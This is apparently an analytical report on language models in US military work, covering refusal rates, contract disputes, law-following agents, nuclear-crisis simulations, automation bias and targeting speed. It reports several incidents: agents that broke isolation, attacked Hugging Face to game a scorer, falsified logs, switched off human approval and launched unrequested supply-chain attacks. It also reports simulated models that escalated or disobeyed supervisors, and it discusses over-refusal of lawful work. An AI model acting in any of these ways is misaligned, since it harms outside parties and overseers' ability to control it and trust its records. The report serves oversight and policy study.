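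Even a good model's refusals would mostly be mistakes, because unlawful requests are presumably rare. Suppose soldiers make a million requests and 100 are unlawful. A model that refuses 95% of unlawful requests and 1% of lawful ones would refuse 95 unlawful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. An officer who assumed that every refusal was an error would be right about 99% of the time, and would soon stop paying attention to refusals. People who want models to refuse to help with war crimes therefore have as much reason as the Pentagon to reduce refusals of ordinary work.

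A supplier could test its own model, but not with the orders and added instructions the model will get on the Pentagon's platform, so the government would have to test the installed version. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes militaries for using AI targeting aids without transparent testing, which makes it harder to comply with the law of war. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states may rely too much on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

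### Government-tuned models and "minimal refusal rates"

The public knows little about how often government-tuned models refuse. Training a model on military subjects doesn't necessarily change its refusals. EdgeRunner's 20B model, tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost the same share as the public OpenAI model it was built on. A supplier that wants fewer refusals has to train for that separately. Whoever holds a model's weights can also remove many of its refusals, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate on other tasks.

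The best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted is the disputed contract document that The Intercept obtained. The document, labelled "P00003", is an expanded version of OpenAI's July 2025 contract. It lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper with both sides' signatures indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.

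OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document looked like an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's answers were less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When it asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer on the case said it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon official suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the mix-up, promised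 a full account, and then stopped replying.

A clerical mistake is plausible, since agencies do release the wrong version of a document, and OpenAI's denial is specific and firm. Bliss's statement covers only "active" contracts, though, and a later agreement replaced this version on 27 February. Publishing the final P00003 could settle the matter. Neither denial indicates how often the Mission Models refuse.

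The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want such a term if its staff were getting anything like the refusals in the veterans' test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". Both readings are possible because the wording doesn't distinguish refusals of lawful requests from refusals of unlawful ones. A supplier could meet the target by teaching the model to recognise lawful requests or, probably more easily, by teaching it to obey everyone. A better clause would set a low limit on refusals of lawful requests and a separate minimum for refusals of unlawful ones.

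In the Vals AI test, the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 was far more willing to mark targets than a model from a year earlier, but it also marked the Iranian school in most of its responses.

### What Claude's constitution covers

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of when it wants Claude to refuse. In January 2026 it released a 79-page "constitution" that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company trains Claude on such texts because it hopes that a model that understands the reasons for its values will apply them sensibly in new situations.

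*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points to a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This seems to cover some of the uses of an army or intelligence agency that people fear most.

But the constitution can only shape the models that Anthropic trains on it, and it isn't a contract with Claude's customers. It says it was written for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

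Abiri concludes that the passage about the soldier does not govern the version of Claude that soldiers use, and that the limits in the Pentagon dispute came from the contract. He is right about the document's scope, but the phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open how much of the same training the military versions got. The appeals court found that trained restrictions blocked some government tasks, so Anthropic had evidently not removed all of them. Outsiders can't tell which ones remained, because the company hasn't published an equivalent document for those models.

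One practical reason for a separate version is that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the business that deploys Claude, and that business's instructions above the user's. If the Pentagon used Claude under this ranking, a commander's instructions would rank below Anthropic's, which is almost exactly what the government says it fears.

Abiri also objects to a company deciding what its model should refuse, however thoughtful its reasons. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, proposed principles for an AI system. Their list and the company's overlapped by only about half. He thinks public institutions should decide, and legislation is one obvious way to do that.

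### The soldier's duty to disobey

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey "manifestly" (obviously) unlawful ones, as Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains. In Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a former military lawyer who approved airstrikes in Iraq says that a pilot should drop a bomb once the people responsible have judged the target in good faith, but a platoon leader should refuse an order to shoot a prisoner.

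O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, make a similar proposal for AI agents that do high-stakes government work. Developers would train these agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, including the Constitution and criminal law, even under orders. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever directs them and will break the law when it helps that person.

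The proposal starts from the fact that governments need people to carry out their orders. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president who orders a navy commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Even if the courts could not punish the president, the commandos could go to prison, which gives each of them a strong reason to refuse. The threat of prison would not deter an AI agent, so if agents replaced enough of the staff, carrying out an unlawful order would take far fewer willing people.

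Suing the government afterwards is a poor substitute, because legal immunities protect many officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also point out that the law currently binds people, so a model cannot, strictly speaking, break it. They suggest giving AI agents legal duties without rights. Congress could then refuse to fund an agent until the government had shown, by a set method, that the agent follows the law. The matched-pair test could be part of that method.

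This proposal avoids much of the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers. A model that refuses only illegal orders allows every lawful use, so a supplier could sell it under a contract for "all lawful uses". Elected legislators, rather than a company's managers, would set its limits. The Pentagon might still object that the model would sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake.

The harder problem is who decides what the law means. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that waterboarding prisoners was lawful, but the department later withdrew that opinion. A model that accepted the government's legal opinions would have helped with the waterboarding, while one that relied on its own reading of the law would have overruled the executive's lawyers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this as an open question and think there are good arguments that Congress could require law-following agents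 without intruding on the president's powers. They also leave open how strictly an agent should obey unclear laws.

They focus on domestic powers that the American government uses against its own people, such as surveillance, investigations and prosecutions. Yet their proposal would not stop some of the surveillance that worries Anthropic. No statute clearly forbids an agency from having a model read purchased files on a million Americans, so a law-following model would have no reason to refuse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that laws written for humans may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI.

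The results of training are also uncertain. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone would know that an agent obeys the law as carefully when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase would make it disregard the law. The experiment in which models wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year suggests that ordinary testing could miss such a phrase.

### What a model can see of its task

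The most serious objection to relying on refusal is that a model is often given only a fragment of the job. Suppose an officer wants to kill a journalist abroad and make it look like a strike on a militant. The officer asks a model to translate some messages, match a phone number to an address, estimate how much of a building a certain bomb would destroy, and find an aircraft free on Thursday. An honest targeting team might make all of those requests. Only someone who knew whose phone it was would recognize the crime, and the officer could tell the model that it belonged to a militant commander.

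Human soldiers face the same problem. The former military lawyer writes that individual service members don't have enough information to judge most orders, and that an army can't fight if each of them tries. That is why they have a legal duty to refuse only when an order is obviously illegal. A platoon leader told to shoot a prisoner can see that the prisoner is unarmed and in custody, and so can tell that the order is illegal. A model that receives one question and two documents will rarely have such clear evidence, and the people who run the platform choose which documents it receives.

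Defenders of law-following AI can reply that they mean agents, which carry out long tasks and see much more. An agent that planned the whole strike, from the phone number to the aircraft, would be more likely to notice that the target was a journalist. The system could also require users to state the purpose and legal basis of certain requests. An officer could lie, but the lie would be on record for an investigator.

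These replies are somewhat persuasive, but they work least well for the simple question-and-answer uses that are common today. To judge its orders properly, an agent may also need to look through files that nobody asked it to open, and commanders already worry about agents that exceed their instructions. The agent might then misinterpret what it finds and abandon a lawful operation halfway through.

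Refusal is most contentious when the machine is a weapon. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. The paper also argues that people who call for fail-safes are often asking for refusal without saying so, because a weapon that aborts its attack when civilians come near is refusing a command. Lawyers have taken the idea seriously for some time. For example, Grimal and Pollard ask in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* whether a robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful.

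*'I'm afraid I can't do that'*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a dilemma. More than 50 countries have promised that military AI will operate within a responsible human chain of command, and a weapon that can refuse orders seems to fall outside that chain. Without that ability, though, it would carry out an illegal order. According to the article, armed forces must show either that weapons can be ethical without refusing, or that refusal can be reliable and leave people in control.

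The conflict is milder for a model that advises or plans, because its refusal only withholds help. The officer can still do the work by hand or ask a colleague. A model could also decline until a named person approved the request and recorded a reason, which would keep the decision with the chain of command. That person couldn't be the officer who gave the order, since an officer who intended to commit a crime would approve it. A military lawyer outside the unit would be a better choice, if there were time to reach one.

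## Whether the models are reliable enough for these roles

A model that obeyed every lawful order and refused every unlawful one could still give a commander bad advice or take actions nobody asked for. Researchers have tested the models' judgement mainly by having them run imaginary countries in a crisis. The evidence that agents exceed their instructions is newer, and most of it comes from the summer of 2026, when agents under test attacked real organisations. Such tests reveal what can go wrong, but they can't prove that dangerous failures are rare enough, which is why Heidy Khlaaf wants to keep the models out of targeting.

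### Models as heads of state

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, the same model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

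All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the simulation began without a conflict. The escalation often came in sudden jumps that the researchers couldn't predict. Nuclear actions were rare among the four models whose developers had trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm. They made up at most 0.21% of a model's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. For GPT-3.5, though, 0.21% meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation that began without a conflict. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without that training. In one case its stated reason was "We have it! Let's use it," and nuclear actions made up about 7% of its total.

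The difference between the raw and trained models is somewhat relevant to government-tuned models. A model with fewer refusals is still a trained model, and its judgement isn't necessarily worse. But refusals come from the same late stage of training that shapes the rest of a model's behaviour, so a supplier that changes them should check whether the model's advice has changed too.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer and more elaborate game. Two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, confront each other over territory. On each turn, both leaders assess the situation and predict the other's move. They then announce an intended action and privately choose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games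 against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a player threatened the other's homeland with a nuclear strike. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 picked a lesser nuclear step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. Nuclear moves made an opponent back down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

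The rules probably explain much of this. On each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Some scenarios included a warning to a player that the opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as ambitious with a high tolerance for risk. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly.

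### One model in three tests

The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that alarming figures such as Payne's 95% depend heavily on the test. Researchers published two other tests of the same model in August 2026.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice instead of having them make the decisions. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the military. Each of their 76 crisis scenarios offered five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. They varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

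*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a kind of board game. The model advises a country called Alpha on its final move against Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guarantees victory without retaliation, and the instructions tell the model that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, usually recommended a launch even when Alpha was certain to win without one.

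| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Lead a state against another model, with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Lead a state against another model, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Pick one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Advise Alpha on its last move, in English | 100% of answers |

Results from the crisis games and the multiple-choice questions differ partly because the first are counted per game and the second per answer. An average game in Payne's tournament had two players and about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. A large gap remains, presumably because the scoring rewards escalation and opponents escalate too. An official could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 is too aggressive to advise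 a general, depending on which test they chose.

The deadline may not fully explain the difference between the first two rows, because Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Touchent better isolated the effect of wording. When Alpha was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When the instruction asked for the analysis in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. A user could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to change the advice.

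Users might also be able to benefit from this sensitivity, because if one sentence can make a model more aggressive, another may make it more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats escalation as a problem to manage rather than a reason to give up on the models. This would only work if someone tested the wording on the actual system and retested it whenever the model changed.

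A change in a model's advice isn't always a mistake. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when North Korea was the country deciding, and in 10% when it was the United States. Real states have different nuclear policies, and the models sometimes took them into account. A quarter of the answers about China that the researchers read closely mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

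No people took any of these tests, so nobody knows how often officers or diplomats would have chosen the same options. People who play strategy games may use imaginary nuclear weapons freely when the rules reward it. The closest human comparison is Max Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which national security experts and language models faced the same US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Touchent quotes the paper's own, more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend on the scenario.

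### What a game shows about an adviser

In Payne's games, each choice a model made took effect at once, but a general can ignore a model's advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His 95% figure therefore isn't a forecast of what would happen if the Pentagon used these models for planning. An officer would probably notice and reject an absurd recommendation to launch.

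Omissions from the advice would be harder to notice. Suppose a staff officer asks for three ways to respond to a blockade, and the model offers a warning, a naval deployment and a limited strike. All three might be competent plans, and the officer might not notice the missing compromise. The commander would then choose among three degrees of pressure. If models do avoid concessions, as they did in Payne's games, this seems a more realistic danger than a model that recommends nuclear war.

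Some evidence suggests that the models don't avoid concessions in general. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of questions and let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. The coders matched most of the 40 proposals to the model's usual answer. Of the 12 that differed, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. On arms control, the models rejected the listed options in 14 answers and suggested cooperation with conditions attached in all of them. The lack of concessions in Payne's games may therefore be due more to his scoring than to the models.

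Inconsistent advice is a better-established problem. A model asked each crisis question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, some of its answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. Human advisers disagree too, but a commander usually knows when they do. An officer who asks a model once can't see this variation, and two headquarters could ask the same model the same question and get contradictory plans.

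A planning platform could ask each question several times and show the spread of answers. This would be inexpensive, and officers could see when an answer was close to random. They still wouldn't know whether a consistent answer was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on crisis questions, giving five matching answers in 72% of cases, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

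All of this matters more if officers tend to trust the model too much than if they treat it as one opinion among several. The tests also provide little evidence about most of the work the models are known to do, such as summarising cables. The Vals AI test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school as a military target, is closer to Maven's work than any nuclear game is. Crisis simulations are most relevant to tools that draft courses of action, where a model's tendencies could influence which plans a commander sees.

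### The break-in at Hugging Face

An officer can't reject an action that an agent has already taken. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. A year later, agents also disregarded their limits outside a simulation.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

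METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A flaw in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions was withheld. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR did not check OpenAI's separate account of the incident.

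OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them on its own systems, so it could see far more than a supplier can on a classified network.

The incident also weakens the case for relying on logs. The investigators found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications they saw were all small, and they could still reconstruct most of what happened. But Wei and Shu propose that the state record every prompt and intervention, which would work only if the agents couldn't alter the records.

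Military cyber work can involve impossible tasks, as the test did. Nobody knows for certain before an operation whether a foreign network has a weakness that an agent can use, and an agent that won't accept failure may look for another way in. The test may still differ from military work because it gave agents an incentive to cheat. One of the models was also an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used only internally, although the released GPT-5.6 Sol took part too.

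### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem during a cyber test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including attacks on real people and organisations. The institute said it knew of no real-world harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, it said the agent acted this way because it persistently pursued its assigned goal.

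The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. His point is a good one for ordinary customers, who use the models with those filters on, but it is less reassuring for a military cyber unit, which might need both internet access and a model without the filters.

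The institute's next published result came from a full simulation, so the agents could not harm anyone outside it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the cyber filters off, carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Supply-chain attacks compromise software that other people rely on.

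A cyber unit would run an agent many times. If each run has the same chance *p* of such an attack and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For Astra, with a 29.2% chance per run, that is about 97%. For Sol, with a 6.3% chance per run, it is about 48%.

These figures don't carry over directly to real use. A simulation may offer an agent a tempting outside target that most real tasks don't, and a deployed agent would have different instructions, tools and filters. The runs also may not be independent. Suppose 29.2% of tasks always led to an attack and the others never did. Ten runs of one randomly chosen task would then all have the same result, so the chance of seeing any attack would still be only 29.2%.

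The two models ranked in the opposite order in another test. *Socket's GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 deployment tasks, in which Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour (about one in 1,600 tasks) and Sol had 73 (about one in 740). These much lower rates suggest that the institute tested the models in an unusually demanding setting. But an organisation that gave Astra a million such tasks could still expect about 630 serious flags. The flagged cases included reading workplace messages with a credential the agent had extracted, and turning off the requirement that a person approve each action.

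### When breaking in is the job

A military cyber unit that wants an agent to attack an enemy's network can't ban it from hacking altogether, as most companies can, so it has to rely on the agent to respect the list of permitted targets. The public record doesn't show whether American forces already use frontier models this way.

Training a model to refuse harmful tasks offers little help here, because breaking into an enemy's air-defence server may take the same steps as breaking into a hospital's server next to it. The only difference is that the orders permit only the first. The Hugging Face attack suggests that even an agent that recognises this difference may ignore it.

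The orders may also leave the boundary unclear. An enemy's military network might run on computers rented from a company in a neutral country and use software that volunteers maintain for millions of other users. An order to get into the network doesn't settle whether the agent may go through the company's systems or tamper with the software. A human operator could stop and ask a lawyer, but an agent trained to finish its task might carry on, as the UK institute's agents did.

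A mistake of this kind could also worsen a crisis. In 86% of Payne's games, an accident made a move go further than the player intended. The player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move. A government that found an American agent in its hospitals' computers would similarly see only the intrusion, and might not believe Washington's explanation that it was an accident.

AI agents used in intelligence work raise a different problem, because their limits usually concern which data they may read. An agent looking for a foreign spy might find a credential for a database of Americans' messages and search it without asking, much as Astra read the workplace messages. If no official had told it to, it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the ban on intentional surveillance in OpenAI's contract.

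Limits enforced outside the model are more promising than instructions to it. A unit could give an agent access only to approved addresses and databases, keep its credentials to a minimum, end each run after a short time and require a person to approve every new target. An agent that only summarises secret cables can run on a network with no route to the internet, which makes a mistake much easier to contain. An offensive cyber agent has to reach the enemy's systems, so its operators can't isolate it in the same way. The case for trusting today's agents is therefore much weaker for cyber attack than for analysis on a closed network.

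### Secret safety measures and the value of testing

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the US administration was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies proposed ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. The public doesn't know what the measures require, whether they apply to classified networks, or who checks that the companies follow them.

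Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of how a laboratory contains its agents could help someone get around the controls. But that doesn't justify hiding everything, because the White House could say which agency is responsible, which kinds of system the measures cover and how many serious incidents have occurred without revealing how the controls work.

Supporters of military AI can reply that these incidents show that testing works. Engineers crash cars on purpose to find faults before drivers do, and a failed crash test doesn't show that all cars are unsafe. This reply fits the simulated test of Astra well. The institute found a serious fault without exposing real targets to it, and anyone planning to use the model for cyber work now knows to restrict what it can access.

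It doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, where the test itself caused the damage and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. The 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's earlier test also took place outside a simulation. One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in "The Hugging Face attack surprised me" on *Planned Obsolescence*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". In a secret operation, a victim would also be less likely to raise the alarm. A foreign company that found a stray American agent might not know whose it was, and would have little reason to tell the Pentagon.

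The military would still have to test its own version of each system because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, a model may behave differently once an organisation adds its own instructions, documents and tools. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves little time for testing, and the board that waives obstacles to adoption could let an agent into service despite an alarming test result.

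## Whether human approval works as a limit

When a model marks the wrong building, a person is supposed to notice before anyone fires. Every side in the debate relies on this check. Admiral Cooper promises that humans will decide what to shoot. Anthropic's restriction on weapons applies only when no human is in the loop, OpenAI's contract relies on rules that require human control, and the Senate committee wants "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even if language models were kept out of targeting, as Heidy Khlaaf wants, people would still have to approve the targets that narrower software proposed.

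An officer's approval shows that someone had a chance to object. Whether it prevents mistakes depends on what the officer saw, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had refused.

### Advice, confirmation and interruption

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that give the human very different amounts of work. In the earlier example of the analyst with forty vehicles, advice means that the analyst watches the footage, decides which vehicles matter and then asks the model whether it sees anything else. Under confirmation, the model ranks the vehicles first and an officer accepts or rejects each one. Under interruption, the system attacks the vehicles in order unless an officer stops it.

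A careless officer does the least harm when the AI system only gives advice, because nothing happens until a person does the work. If the system needs the officer to confirm its proposal, a click is enough, and the officer may never examine the evidence independently. If the system acts unless the officer interrupts it, an officer who looks away for a minute has in effect approved the action.

Transportation Command's summaries of cables are advice. The public demonstrations of Maven look more like confirmation, because the software proposes each object and a user accepts it. The user still chooses how to strike. Senior officers may see much less. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, relaying a BBC report, cites an unnamed person who watched Palantir demonstrate Maven early in 2026 and said officials used it to compile one-page reports for their superiors. A commander with one page can do little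 except confirm it or ask for more.

There is no public evidence that a frontier model is used in a system that people can only interrupt, but air defences have worked this way for years. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. The paper attributes the accidents partly to an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

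### Experiments on over-trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or enemy. They then saw an adviser's answer, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

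People who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A short training course might therefore make users more trusting before it makes them more careful. However, these rates include people who were right to switch, and the researchers didn't assign levels of knowledge.

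In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. In the rounds where it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

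This is the best evidence that military training helps, and it is fairly encouraging. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so some of the cadets' advantage may come from being better at spotting aircraft, although the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when they heard that the adviser was thoroughly tested. Switching is sensible if the description is true, but officers in a war have to take the Pentagon's or the supplier's word for it.

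Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That would make rejecting correct AI advice a far more common mistake than following wrong advice, but the figure is probably too high. It covers nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment's design leaves two gaps that matter for Maven. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who confirms a target sees the software's answer first. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

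Unlike these experiments, a trial with doctors used a language model as the adviser. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest, although they had roughly 12 minutes per case and could consult other sources.

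Better software won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven identify 500 targets correctly has less reason to check the next one carefully.

### Lavender, the earlier case

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the site *Local Call* reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly checking that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

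The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

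If each review took 20 seconds, as the officers said, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when a commander chose how much uncertainty to tolerate. At a 10% error rate, that decision would have put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and a reviewer who checked only their sex would have removed few of them.

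### Minutes per target in Iran

The American campaign against Iran hit targets faster than any recent one. According to CSIS, it hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, found that American and Israeli forces together hit about twice as many targets in the first days as Israel did at the start of its bombardment of Gaza in 2023. After three weeks the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). That fits Central Command's total of over 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 317 a day.

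How much of this went through Claude is still disputed. Several unnamed former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon had used Claude in operations against Iran until about the end of September. Staff fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other language models, partly to identify possible targets. This seems to conflict with Emil Michael's statement that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier. The BBC's sources may have been describing other systems, or one side is wrong.

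The pace allows a rough estimate of how long a reviewer could have spent on each target. Suppose 20 people each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets, with one person per target. Together they would have 14,400 minutes a day. The figure of 20 is based on a CSIS account of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people. The original cell had needed over 2,000.

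| Reviewers | 300 targets a day | 500 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 80 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

The bottom row makes the old method look better than it was, because most of those 2,000 people were not reviewing targets. The figures in the other rows could be too low or too high, because the number of reviewers in the Iran campaign isn't public and staff can examine a fixed site, such as a missile base, long before a war. Twenty people with five days to check the first 1,000 targets would have had 72 minutes for each. If the same twenty people had only one day, and three of them had to check each target in turn, each check would have had to take less than five minutes.

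Fourteen minutes is slightly more than the doctors had for each case. It might be enough for a radar station in a desert, but not for a building in a town that no one has examined in years. A commander who personally approved every target on the first day would have had 43 seconds for each, and less if they also spent time on other parts of the war.

### The school at Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September. Officials involved in it told reporters about a series of preventable failures, but all asked not to be named.

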